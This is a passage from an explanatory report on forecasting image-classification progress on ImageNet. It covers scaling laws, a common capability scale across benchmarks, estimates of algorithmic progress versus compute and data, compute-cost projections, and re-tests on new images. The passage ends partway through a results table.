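Here *x* might be the number of training images. The exponent *c* is negative, so the first term shrinks as *x* grows. *E∞* is the irreducible error, which remains however large *x* becomes. If *E∞* is zero, the law is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes. Researchers can test the law quickly, unlike a trend over years, by training small models, forecasting the error of a large one and then training the large one to check.

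In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu measured how error changed with the amount of training data in translation, language modelling, speech recognition and image classification. For images, they trained ResNets on portions of ImageNet, from one photograph per class up to 800, and searched for the best model size for each portion. With fewer than about 25 photographs per class, the networks did little better than guessing. Above that, top-1 and top-5 error followed power laws with exponents of −0.309 and −0.488 respectively.

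Doubling the number of photographs removed about 19% of top-1 errors and 29% of top-5 errors. Halving the top-1 error would take over nine times as many photographs, while halving the top-5 error would take about four times as many. A forecaster therefore can't apply one measure's rate of improvement to the other, even for the same networks and images.

Hestness and colleagues also found that better designs lowered the whole curve without making it steeper. If this holds generally, a scaling law can forecast what more data will do for an existing design, but a new design can still lower the error suddenly. Their evidence comes mainly from language and speech, where they compared different kinds of network, whereas for images they used only ResNets. They expected every curve to flatten eventually, partly because of wrong labels, but hadn't reached that stage in any real application. Their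 image results are fits to errors they had already measured, so they show that the curve is smooth but not how well it forecasts.

The most direct test on ImageNet came from Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*. They varied the number of training images, *n*, and the number of parameters, *m*, together. The core of their formula is

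*s* = *n*^(−*α*) + *b* × *m*^(−*β*) + *s∞*,

with one term for the shortage of data, one for the shortage of parameters and a constant for what neither can fix. A second step converts *s* into an error rate:

*E* = *E₀* × *s* / √(*s*² + *η*²)

*E₀* is the error from pure guessing, 99.9% with 1,000 classes, and *η* sets where the model begins to do better than that. The formula gives roughly *E₀* when *s* is much larger than *η*, and an error proportional to *s* when *s* is much smaller.

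They fitted this formula to ResNets with at most a sixteenth of ResNet-50's parameters, trained on at most an eighth of the images, and used it to forecast the errors of the larger networks. They estimated the formula's five constants from 20 small runs and forecast the results of six large ones. The forecasts were too high by 4.5% of the true error on average, with a standard deviation of 4.7%. For a true error of 25%, that average overestimate is about one percentage point.

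That is far better than either of the forecasts over time. The problem was also easier, because the researchers kept the network design and all the training settings fixed, so the forecast didn't have to account for the invention of better networks. The method also needs small runs that have already learned something. On datasets of aircraft, textures and video stills, Rosenfeld and colleagues got poor forecasts from the smallest runs, which were still close to random guessing.

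Their estimate of the irreducible error did much worse as a limit on ImageNet. The constants they fitted to ImageNet imply a floor between 19% and 20% top-1 error, or a maximum accuracy of about 81%. The record was already 86.4% when the paper appeared in September 2019. That model had extra training data, but by 2022 another had reached 86.7% using only the 1,000-category images. The floor applied to one kind of network, widened under fixed settings, and a different design could go below it. On CIFAR-10 the fitted floor was practically zero.

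Other researchers also disagree about floors. Meir, Sardi and colleagues (2022), in *Power-law Scaling to Assist with Key Challenges in Artificial Intelligence*, describe the error on handwritten digits as a power law that falls to zero as the training set grows. This may fit the sizes they tested, but wrong labels would eventually stop the error from falling. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) notes that theorists have explained the power law but not the plateau at the end. Forecasters therefore have to estimate the floor from the same few data points as the rest of the curve.

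Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Vision Transformers*, looked for the plateau with much larger models. They trained vision transformers with between five million and two billion parameters on up to three billion images, using from under one to more than 10,000 core-days on Google's TPUv3 chips. They then plotted the lowest error achieved for each amount of compute, *C*. Over a more than hundredfold range of compute, the results followed a power law, but they bent away from it at both ends, which led to the formula

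*E* = *a*(*C* + *d*)^(−*b*) + *c*.

The constant *d* matters for tiny models, which get some answers right with almost no training. The constant *c* is the error floor. The largest models had begun to improve less than the straight line implied, so extending the line from smaller models would have overestimated their performance. Zhai and colleagues fitted the curve to models they had already trained, so, like Baidu's, it describes known results rather than testing a forecast.

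Their experiments also show that factors other than compute can shift the curve. Switching from a collection of 300 million photographs to one of nearly three billion improved ImageNet results by about 1% for both small and large models, with model size and training length unchanged. Changing one setting in the final layer greatly improved results with only a few labelled examples per class. A curve fitted before either change would have overestimated the error after it.

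### A good fit can be a bad forecast

Most of these studies judged a formula by how closely it matched existing error measurements. Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022), in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, show why this is risky. They trained a vision transformer on Google's 300-million-image collection and tracked its "10-shot" error on ImageNet, measured by training only a simple final classifier on ten labelled photographs per class. They then fitted the power law with a floor to the results from the first 500 million training examples.

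Exponents from −0.24 to −0.40 fitted almost equally well, because a steep fall towards a high floor looks much like a gentle fall towards a low one when the data cover only part of the curve. The best fit was −0.24, but −0.40 gave the best forecast of the error between one and two billion examples. Ten times as much data removes 42% of the error above the floor if the exponent is −0.24, and 60% if it is −0.40.

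Alabdulmohsin and colleagues proposed a more flexible formula:

(*E* − *E∞*) / (*E₀* − *E*)^*α* = *βx^c*

If *α* is zero, this is the ordinary power law with a floor. If *α* is larger, the curve can also be flat near *E₀*, the level of guessing, so the early results distort the rest of the fit less. They tested the formula on artificial data with 20% of the labels flipped at random, so they knew the true floor. The ordinary law gave good forecasts only when they left out the small training sets, while the new formula gave good forecasts with or without them.

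They also compared it with three older formulas on 72 image classification tasks, which combined six networks, four datasets and three numbers of labelled examples. For each task they fitted the first half of the curve and forecast the second, and the new formula was more accurate overall. This is a fairer test than closeness of fit, but it only covers forecasts up to twice the fitted range, so someone forecasting a model with a hundred times the data still has little evidence about which formula to trust.

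Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, join several power laws smoothly so that the curve can bend more than once. Their formula can describe errors that rise before they fall again, as well as abilities that appear suddenly after a long flat stretch. They report that its extrapolations are "considerably more accurate" than those of other formulas on their set of tasks. They also use it to study the limits of prediction. If the curve bends only beyond the largest model anyone has trained, the existing points may contain no sign of it, and the formula could then describe the bend only afterwards.

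Even the basic power law has been tested less than its popularity suggests. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, calls it only a good candidate, because studies of deep networks seldom compared it statistically with other formulas. Many instead relied on the points looking straight on a chart. Rosenfeld's and Alabdulmohsin's teams provide stronger evidence because both held some results out of the fit to test it.

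### From size to date

A scaling law predicts the error at a given size, but not when anyone will build a model that large. If Baidu's exponent for top-1 error continued to hold, cutting a ResNet-50's error from 23.85% to 9%, roughly the current record, would take about 23 times as many labelled photographs of the same kind, or some 30 million. The timing depends on whether someone thinks a better score is worth the cost of labelling them.

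Vision models grew more slowly than language models. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) notes that the largest language models had more than 100 billion parameters, while the largest vision transformer that used all its parameters on every image had four billion. A forecaster in 2021 who had a perfect curve for vision transformers, but assumed that they would grow as fast as language models, would have predicted the right error rates years too early. Djolonga and colleagues then trained a model with 22 billion parameters, more than five times as many, so growth in size was not smooth either.

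Small differences in the growth rate matter a great deal. If training compute doubles every six months, as Sevilla and colleagues found for notable AI systems of all kinds, it grows tenfold in about 20 months, compared with about 40 months if it doubles every year.

Better methods also make forecasting harder. When Zhai's team fitted its curve for vision transformers in 2021, the published record of 90.2% belonged to a convolutional network trained with Meta Pseudo Labels, which the curve didn't cover. Forecasting the record by date requires predicting the error at each model size, how fast models grow and when better methods arrive. Researchers have shown they can predict the error to within a few per cent when extrapolating moderately, but model growth depends on budgets and better methods depend on inventions.

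### Joining many benchmarks on one scale

Even a perfect forecast for one benchmark is of little use after it saturates. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, try to get round this by placing many tests on one scale. Most of them work at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, and Google DeepMind funded the study. They give each model a capability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *α*. The expected score is

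score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

This is an S-curve again, with capability in place of time and a ceiling of 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope shows how quickly scores rise as models improve, and it is lower for a benchmark that mixes very easy and very hard questions.

For example, two tests that both have a slope of 1 can be joined through a model that takes both. Model A scores 90% on the easy test and 20% on the hard one, so the hard test must be about 3.6 units more difficult if a single capability produces both scores. Model B takes only the hard test and scores 60%, which puts it 1.8 units above A. The formula then gives B an expected score of 98% on the easy test. With enough overlap of this kind, researchers can compare a model from 2025 with one from 2023 even if the two have no test in common.

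Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. Since the scale has no natural zero or unit, they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense in language, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65.

The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Extending the line gives a capability of about 4.4 by October 2028. When the researchers refitted the statistical model 100 times, leaving out random sets of benchmarks, the median rate was 0.54, so the trend did not depend on a handful of benchmarks.

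The choice of years matters more. The 0.55 figure uses data from 2023 onwards. Including the sparser results from earlier years lowers the rate to 0.42 and the 2028 forecast to about 3.8. The two forecasts differ by more than a year of progress at the 0.55 rate.

The researchers also checked what the method would have forecast in September 2024, a date they chose as a hard case. The forecast would have been slightly too low. Models trained to reason at length before answering appeared soon afterwards and set every later record in the data. The ImageNet forecast of 2011 also relied on results from before an important change in method, but its error was much larger.

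A separate analysis of the data found that the rate of progress nearly doubled after April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. The change may be real, but the same procedure also found an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none. A forecaster who extends the faster rate is therefore relying on fairly weak evidence that the change is permanent.

One unit is also hard to interpret. On WinoGrande, the gap of about one unit between GPT-4 and GPT-5 corresponds to a rise in the expected score from 83% to 93%, but we can't tell from this which new jobs GPT-5 can do. Ho's team tried to convert the scale into the "time horizon" from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The capability score accounts for 85% of the variation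 in the logarithm of the time horizon. By the fitted formula, a gain of 0.55 units a year means that the time horizon doubles about every four months.

Hours of human work are easier to picture than capability units, but the results still depend on which years the researchers choose and which people they time. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days for models released from 2019 to early 2025, and 143 days for those from 2024 alone. On one set of real programming problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the software. The tasks were also nearly all about software, so a time horizon of one hour is little evidence that a model can do an hour's work examining photographs.

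Image tasks are one area where a single capability score works poorly. On GeoBench, a test that uses images, Google's Gemini models did better than their overall capability implied, and several of Anthropic's Claude models did worse. On a programming test the pattern was roughly the reverse. Ho's team cites another analysis of much the same data that found a second pattern besides general capability, in which models that were strong at programming tended to be weak at vision and mathematics. A general index could therefore mislead someone forecasting vision, even if its overall trend continues.

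The index doesn't extend the ImageNet record either, because its 38 benchmarks include neither ImageNet nor CIFAR-10. Linking the old tests to the new ones would require models with scores on both, but most ImageNet record holders could only sort pictures into categories, so they couldn't attempt a test like WinoGrande. An index made only of vision tests would be more practical, because the same models can be scored on several of them. Zhai's team, for example, compared its model with earlier ones on ImageNet and four other sets of vision tests.

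## Where the gains came from: compute, data and better methods

ImageNet scores rose because developers used more compute, trained on more photographs and found better methods. Forecasters want to separate these causes because any one can slow down while the others continue. A laboratory may run out of money for chips, for example, while its researchers still have ideas. In the most detailed estimate, compute and better methods each account for about 45% of the progress, and data accounts for the other 10%. How fast methods improved is much less certain, and experiments on old networks show that gains credited to new designs often came from better training.

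"Better methods" here means any change that lets developers reach the same accuracy with less compute or fewer images, such as a new network design or training procedure. Researchers call this algorithmic progress.

### Fitting one formula to a hundred models

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, studied more than a hundred vision models from the previous decade. For each model, they needed the ImageNet accuracy, publication year, number of training images and training compute. They estimated compute for some models by multiplying the number of operations the network performs on one image by the number of images it processed during training. For the others, they used the training time and the peak speed of the chips, often assuming that the chips ran at 30% of that speed.

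They then fitted this formula to the data:

*P* = σ(*α₁* + *α₂t* + *α₃* ln *C*) × σ(*β₁* + *β₂t* + *β₃* ln *D*)

*P* is the predicted accuracy, *C* the training compute, *D* the number of training images and *t* the number of years since 2012. The function σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)) is the same S-curve, here running from 0 to 1. The formula multiplies a compute factor by a data factor, so the predicted accuracy is high only if both factors are high. If the data factor is 0.8, no amount of compute can raise the predicted accuracy above 80%.

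The terms containing *t* represent better methods. Over time, *α₂t* raises the compute factor even if compute stays the same, and *β₂t* raises the data factor even if the data stays the same. When both factors are close to 1, the formula becomes a scaling law in which the error is the sum of a compute term and a data term that both shrink every year. The formula allows accuracy to approach 100%, so it ignores the limit that wrong labels impose.

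The rate of progress follows from the fitted constants. Doubling the compute adds *α₃* ln 2 inside the compute factor, and one year of better methods adds *α₂*. The time in which better methods are worth one doubling of compute is therefore

*T* = *α₃* ln 2 / *α₂*.

To estimate the uncertainty, the researchers refitted the formula to many random resamples of their data. The average *T* was nine months, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 25 months. The interval is wide partly because very different sets of constants fit the data almost equally well, so a small change in the sample can make the fit switch from one set to another.

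### What the interval means over five years

| Compute needed halves every | Saving in one year | Saving in five years | Later cost of a $1 million training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8-fold | 33,000-fold | $31 |
| 9 months | 2.5-fold | 100-fold | $9,800 |
| 25 months | 1.4-fold | 5.3-fold | $190,000 |

The last column shows what it would cost to reach the same accuracy five years later if the price of computing stayed fixed. At the fast end of the range, almost anyone could repeat today's best result by then, but at the slow end it would still take a well-funded group. The slow end is close to Moore's law, the rule of thumb that chip density doubles about every two years.

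These savings multiply the effect of any growth in compute. If training compute doubles every six months, as it did for notable AI systems in the 2010s, it grows fourfold a year. If methods also improve at the nine-month rate, the combined effect is equivalent to tenfold growth in compute a year. The fast and slow ends of the interval give 32-fold and 5.6-fold growth.

The table is based on a formula in which methods improve at a constant rate. Erdil and Besiroglu chose a constant rate because most of their models came from the later years, which left too little data to tell whether the pace had changed. Their interval therefore doesn't account for progress speeding up or slowing down.

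### Sharing out the credit

The effect of extra compute depends on the methods used with it, so there is no obvious way to divide the credit between them. Suppose an old model scores 60%. With the new model's compute it would score 70%, with the new model's methods 72%, and with both 78%. If we add the compute first, it accounts for 10 points and the methods for 8. If we add the methods first, they account for 12 points and the compute for 6.

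The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, is an input's average contribution over all the orders in which the inputs can be added. Here it is 8 points for compute and 10 for methods. With data as a third input, there are six orders. Nobody had trained most of the in-between models, such as a 2012 network with 2020 levels of compute, so Erdil and Besiroglu estimated those scores with their fitted formula.

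| From | To | Better methods | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | none added |
| AlexNet | ViT-H/14 | 44% | 44% | 12% |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-H/14 | 35% | 43% | 21% |
| ResNeXt-101 | ViT-e | 30% | 42% | 28% |

ViT-H/14 is the largest vision transformer from 2020, and ViT-e is a bigger one from 2022. Methods mattered most in the early years, when everyone trained on the same 1.3 million photographs. Later developers spent far more on compute and collected far more images, so methods accounted for a smaller share of the gains, even though the formula assumes they kept improving at the same pace.

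Erdil and Besiroglu attribute more than three-quarters of the gains from better methods to savings in compute, and the rest to savings in data. The data share is especially uncertain because the confidence interval for the yearly improvement in data efficiency included zero. Their models therefore don't clearly show that better methods reduced the number of images needed.

The year term also includes the effects of anything else that changed over time. If later teams tuned their models more heavily on the public validation images, their higher scores would look like the result of better methods. Researchers can avoid this problem by training old and new networks themselves and comparing them.

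### How much compute it takes to match AlexNet

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this at OpenAI. They set a fixed target of 79.1% top-5 accuracy, the score of their own copy of AlexNet, and measured how much compute later networks needed to reach it. One pass through all the training images is called an epoch, so the calculation was

training compute = operations per image × images per epoch × epochs needed.

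By 2019, the most efficient network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to train to the same accuracy. The compute required had halved about every 16 months, while Moore's law would have given an 11-fold saving over the same seven years.

| Network | Saving from fewer epochs | Saving per epoch | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 11-fold | 0.38-fold | 4.3-fold |
| MobileNet v1 | 8.2-fold | 1.35-fold | 11-fold |
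| ShuffleNet v2 | 4.5-fold | 5.5-fold | 25-fold |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 22-fold | 2.0-fold | 44-fold |

GoogLeNet used 2.6 times as much computation per epoch as AlexNet, but it reached the target in an eleventh of the epochs. ShuffleNet's gains came more from using less computation per epoch, because its designers replaced many dense connections between filters with sparse ones.

The 44-fold figure depends partly on how the networks were trained. The learning rate sets how much a network changes after each batch of images, and developers usually lower it during training. Hernandez and Brown lowered it smoothly for the later networks instead of in sudden steps, which often made the measured saving two to four times larger with little effect on final accuracy. AlexNet kept its original steps, so part of the 44-fold saving comes from a better schedule rather than better network designs.

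AlexNet also gained only 0.3 points in its last 28 epochs of training. If its developers had stopped after 62 epochs instead of 90, the saving would have been 30-fold. Over seven years, that still means that the compute needed halved about every 17 months.

Hernandez and Brown think the 44-fold figure is more likely to be too low than too high. Developers tune new networks for the best final score, not to reach AlexNet's level quickly. The figure also leaves out AlexNet's own contribution, because it measures progress from AlexNet onwards. A 2011 program would have needed extra compute to match AlexNet, if it could have matched it at all.

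They also checked a harder target, the accuracy of the 50-layer network ResNet-50. EfficientNet matched it about four years later with a tenth of the compute, which means the compute needed halved every 17 months. The dollar cost of reaching that accuracy fell much faster. Entrants in the DawnBench contest cut it from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year, but they also benefited from cheaper cloud computing, faster chips and better use of each chip.

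### Why the two rates differ

Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the measured rate of progress toward a fixed accuracy target depends on how hard the target is, and their formula shows why. Suppose better methods raise the data factor from 0.8 to 0.9 without any new images. To score 40%, a model used to need a compute factor of 0.50 and now needs 0.44, a small change. To score 79%, it used to need 0.99 and now needs 0.88, which takes far less compute. A score of 85% used to be impossible with any amount of compute, so the compute saving is infinite.

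In their model, the compute needed to reach 60% top-1 accuracy halves every 7.7 months. The halving time falls to 6.7 months for 80% accuracy, 5.4 months for 84% and less than one month for 88%. A forecaster using a quoted doubling time for efficiency therefore needs to know which accuracy level it refers to.

The choice of target explains only a little of the gap between nine months and 16. AlexNet's top-1 accuracy was around 60%, and at that level the fitted formula still gives a halving time about half as long as Hernandez and Brown's. The difference in how the two teams compared models may matter more. Hernandez and Brown trained their networks with similar modern software and settings, which gave the older designs some of the benefit of later improvements. Erdil and Besiroglu compared models as their developers had published them, so every improvement in training counted as progress.

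The two studies also estimate compute differently. Better software shortens training by helping chips run closer to their top speed. Where Erdil and Besiroglu estimated compute from training time, this speedup would make a model appear to need less compute. Hernandez and Brown counted operations directly, so their estimates exclude the effect.

A third estimate, from *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* by Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), falls between the other two. They related ImageNet error to the compute in published papers and then added a time trend. Three years of better methods reduced error as much as a tenfold increase in compute, which means the compute needed halved about every 11 months. All three rates fall within the interval of 4 to 25 months, but their effects differ widely over five years. Halving every nine months reduces the compute needed by a factor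 of 100, every 11 months by a factor of 44, and every 16 months by a factor of 13.

### Retraining old networks

Developers usually train a new design with the latest procedure and compare it with an older network's published score, so the new design gets credit for training improvements that would have helped the old one too. Several teams have measured this effect by training old networks with modern procedures.

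*ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) improved ResNet-50's accuracy by changing how it was trained, leaving the network itself unchanged. The original training procedure gave 75.3% top-1 accuracy, and the version most researchers downloaded had 76.1%. The new procedure used heavily altered pictures, including blends of two photographs, and taught the network that both objects were present in a blend. The network reached 80.4% without extra images, making almost a fifth fewer errors than the downloaded version.

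Some of this improvement came from compute, because the best procedure used 600 epochs instead of 90. But the team's least compute-intensive procedure reached 78.1% with slightly more than half of the original computation, by training for 100 epochs on pictures 160 pixels wide instead of 224. So about half of the gain needed no additional compute.

Luck isn't a plausible explanation either. Wightman and colleagues used a training procedure of intermediate length to train the network 100 times from different random starting points, and every score fell between 79.5% and 80.0%.

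The retraining also closed an accuracy gap between designs. EfficientNet-B2, a 2019 design that researchers found partly by automated search, had a published accuracy of 80.1%, four points above the usual figure for ResNet-50. When both were trained with the team's longest procedure, they each scored 80.4%, so EfficientNet-B2's lead in accuracy had come from training. It still has an advantage in efficiency, since it uses about a quarter as much computation per image as ResNet-50.

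This comparison favours ResNet-50, because the researchers had developed the procedure for it. The same procedure lowered the score of a larger EfficientNet from 82.9% to 81.6%. The team also tuned one procedure for ResNet-50 and another for DeiT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. ResNet-50 scored 0.3 points higher than DeiT-S with its own procedure and 1.2 points lower with the transformer's, so a test using only one of the procedures could have favoured either network.

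In *Revisiting ResNets* (2021), Bello, Fedus and colleagues added improvements to a 200-layer ResNet one at a time. Training changes alone raised its accuracy from 79.0% to 82.2%. Two small design changes, one of them the channel-weighting block from the 2017 competition winner, raised it to 83.4%. The researchers attribute three-quarters of the gain to the training changes.

Their step-by-step results also show how much the order of the changes matters. Training for 350 epochs instead of 90 lowered accuracy by half a point when they tried it early, because the network began to memorise its training images. Longer training helped only after they had added ways to prevent this. The largest single gain, 1.5 points, came from reducing weight decay, an older safeguard against memorising that had become excessive alongside the new ones. In another experiment, without those additions, the same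 reduction lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. The credit for each step therefore depends on the steps before it, a problem that Shapley values are meant to solve.

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, gave more credit to design. They first trained ResNet-50 with a procedure borrowed from vision transformers, which raised its accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%. They then copied features of the Swin transformer, but not its self-attention. Filtering each channel separately and using the saved computation to widen the network helped most, adding a full point. Removing most of the simple mathematical functions between layers added 0.7 points. The finished network, ConvNeXt, reached 82.0%, compared with 81.3% for a Swin transformer that needed about the same computation per image.

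| Study | Starting network | Before | After better training | After design changes too | Share of gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wightman and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 80.4% | – | all |
| Bello and colleagues | ResNet-200 | 79.0% | 82.2% | 83.4% | 73% |
| Liu and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 78.8% | 82.0% | 46% |

The 46% estimate of training's share is probably too low. Wightman's team reached 79.8% with ResNet-50 in 300 epochs, as many epochs as Liu's team used. If that score is the middle step, training accounts for 63% of the rise to 82.0%. But ConvNeXt might also have scored higher with a better training procedure. Training probably produced between half and three-quarters of these gains, although a leaderboard would have shown them as the result of a new design.

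This mostly shifts credit from one kind of better method to another, so methods and compute still deserve roughly equal credit. Some credit does move to compute, because all three teams trained their models for longer than the original developers did. It also suggests that forecasters shouldn't pay too much attention to new designs, since ResNet-50 was six years old when Wightman's team raised its score by more than four points.

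### Convolutional networks at transformer scale

Many researchers believed that vision transformers made better use of large amounts of data and compute than convolutional networks. Smith, Brock and colleagues tested this in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), using NFNet, a convolutional design from 2021. They left the design unchanged, adjusted only simple settings such as the learning rate, and pretrained it on Google's private collection of about four billion labelled images.

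| Model | Type | Top-1 accuracy | Pretraining, TPUv4 core-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | convolutional | 90.3% | 110,000 |
| ViT-g/14 | transformer | 90.2% | 120,000 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | transformer | 90.3% | 130,000 |
| ViT-G/14 | transformer | 90.45% | 280,000 |

The NFNet reached 90.4% accuracy after a change to the fine-tuning. The best published NFNet trained without extra data had 86.8%, so the larger run made about 27% fewer errors with the same family of designs. Data, compute and network size increased together, so their effects can't be separated from this result.

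The chip times in the table are rough. Smith and colleagues estimated their own by eye from typical training speeds, and also estimated how long the transformers would have taken on the newer chips. They had optimised NFNet for those chips, and it ran less well on others. Three of the four researchers had helped to design NFNet, so they weren't neutral. Even so, if transformers had a large advantage at this scale, it should have been visible.

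Extra data also helped ConvNeXt, especially its larger versions. Liu and colleagues found that pretraining on the full ImageNet collection raised the smallest version's accuracy from 82.1% to 82.9%, a gain of 0.8 points. A version with about seven times as many parameters gained 2.3 points, from 84.3% to 86.6%. The benefit of more images therefore depends on having enough compute to train a network large enough to use them.

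### A forecast of prohibitive cost

Thompson's team used its data to warn that progress was about to become unaffordable. The argument began with theory. A deep network usually has more parameters than training images, so developers who double the images should also double the parameters, which multiplies the compute by four. Statistical theory suggests that the error falls at best with the square root of the number of images. Halving the error then takes four times as many images and 16 times the compute. In general,

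compute ∝ (1 / error)⁴.

The published ImageNet results looked much worse than this. The researchers estimated compute by multiplying the number of processors by their speed and the training time, and found that it grew with roughly the 14th power of 1 / error. At that rate, halving the error takes about 16,000 times the compute. They extrapolated this trend from a top-1 error of 11.5%, which was close to the best at the time.

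| Top-1 error | Compute, FLOP | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 11.5% (starting point) | 10²³ | $1 million |
| 5% | 10²⁸ | $100 billion |
| 1% | 10³⁷ | $10²⁰ |

An exponential curve fitted the past results about as well, but it gave a cost of $10¹⁹ for reaching 5% error, a hundred million times higher than the earlier curve. Because two curves that fit the same data give such different costs, neither is a useful estimate.

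Thompson and colleagues did not expect anyone to pay these sums. They forecast that either researchers would find much more efficient methods or progress would stall.

The record error is still about 9%, so the projection for 5% remains untested, but we can check a smaller step. Noisy Student, with an error of 11.6%, took about 295,000 core-hours to train on TPUv3 chips. In 2021 ViT-g/14 reached 9.8% after 210,000 core-hours of pretraining on the same kind of chip. By the 14th-power rule, ViT-g/14 should have needed about 11 times as much compute as Noisy Student, but it used nearly 30% less.

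The team's time trend explains part of the forecast's error. Noisy Student's score and ViT-g/14's are about 17 months apart, and if the compute needed falls tenfold every three years, it falls about threefold in that time. Adjusting for this lowers the forecast to about three and a half times as much compute, which is still five times too high. More data probably also helped, since ViT-g/14 was trained on three billion labelled images.

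The 14th-power estimate was probably too steep to begin with. In Baidu's experiments, which kept the method fixed, halving the top-1 error took about nine times as many photographs. If the number of parameters grows in proportion, that means around 90 times the compute, far less than the 16,000 times implied by the 14th power. Published papers differ in many ways besides compute, and their compute figures are often rough. Such inaccuracies flatten the fitted line between compute and error, which makes each improvement appear to need more compute than it does.

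Other models also passed the projection's starting point despite the projected costs. *CoAtNet* (2021) describes a network that combines convolution with self-attention and reports a top-1 accuracy of 90.88%, or an error of 9.1%. This score falls between ViT-G/14 and the first model soup in the list of ImageNet records, so ViT-G/14 held the record for less time than the leaderboards suggest.

Progress then stalled, as Thompson's team had warned, but this is weak evidence that cost was the reason, because researchers had also lost interest in the benchmark. The team was right that further gains would depend on more efficient methods, but it underestimated how much methods a year away would achieve.

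### Was vision a fair guide to language models?

Hernandez and Brown had some early evidence that methods improved faster in language than in image classification. The Transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models, matched a translation system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute. This means the compute needed halved about every six months. The ImageNet halving times of nine and 16 months would have reduced compute only 16-fold and 5-fold over three years.

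This compares only two systems, and the older one dates from the early days of translation with neural networks, when large improvements may have been easier to find. Hernandez and Brown left open whether their ImageNet rate would apply to other tasks. They thought similar rates were most likely in fields that attract a lot of investment and where everyone agrees progress has been fast, which describes language models well.

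In 2025 Ho and colleagues used their common scale for AI benchmarks, most of which test language models, to estimate how much less compute a newer model needs for the same overall capability. Their estimates of the improvement in efficiency are higher than earlier ones but "broadly consistent with prior work".

The vision studies were therefore a fair guide to the general pattern, in which better methods save compute faster than Moore's law, but their estimates of the rate were probably too low for language. Training compute also accounts for less of the progress in recent language models, because some of them reason at length before answering and developers can improve their results by using more compute on each answer.

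The agreement between the two fields is also a weak test, because an interval of 4 to 25 months is wide enough to include very different rates. It contains both the six-month rate for translation and the 16-month rate for ImageNet. Over five years, the translation rate would cut the compute needed about 1,000-fold, and the ImageNet rate would cut it 13-fold.

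## Re-tests on new images and corrected labels

Researchers tested their models on the same ImageNet photographs for about a decade, so some of the rise in scores could have come from fitting models to those particular pictures. Re-tests on new photographs suggest that most of the progress was real, because models that did better on the old pictures nearly always did better on the new ones. However, scores were 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new ImageNet photographs. Studies of the labels also found that by 2020 some of the gains came from predicting which label the annotators had happened to record.

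### How a test set can wear out

A developer can overfit a test set without ever training on it. Suppose someone builds 100 versions of a network that would all score 80% on an unlimited supply of photographs. On ImageNet's 50,000 public validation pictures, chance typically moves each score by about 0.18 points, so the highest-scoring version will score roughly 0.45 points too high. If other teams then build on that version, they may inherit choices that help only on these pictures.

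Nobody can calculate what a decade of such choices adds up to. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, therefore collected new test pictures for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and ran existing models on them. They split the change in a model's score into three parts:

old accuracy − new accuracy = overfitting to the old pictures + difference in difficulty + chance

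With 10,000 new pictures, chance should change a model's measured accuracy by no more than about one percentage point. The hard part was making the new pictures as difficult as the old ones, so that a large drop would point to overfitting.

### New pictures from the old sources

To make 2,000 new test images for CIFAR-10, the researchers went back to the collection of 80 million tiny images and matched the keywords behind each class. Two of them selected the images, as students had done for the original dataset.

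For ImageNet, they searched the photo-sharing site Flickr, which the original organisers had also used, for photographs uploaded at around the same time as the old ones. Mechanical Turk workers then voted on the candidates, as they had for the original set. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. A clear photograph of a whippet would usually have a higher frequency than one of a whippet half hidden behind a sofa.

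The team mixed original validation images in with the candidates to measure selection frequencies for both. It then chose ten new images for each category, with a spread of frequencies similar to that of the originals, and removed wrongly labelled images by hand.

| Benchmark | Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points | Old and new rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (no deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 31, 31 |
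| CIFAR-10 | Early convolutional network | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 | 30, 30 |
| CIFAR-10 | 110-layer ResNet | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 | 23, 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 1, 1 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64, 64 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21, 21 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1, 3 |

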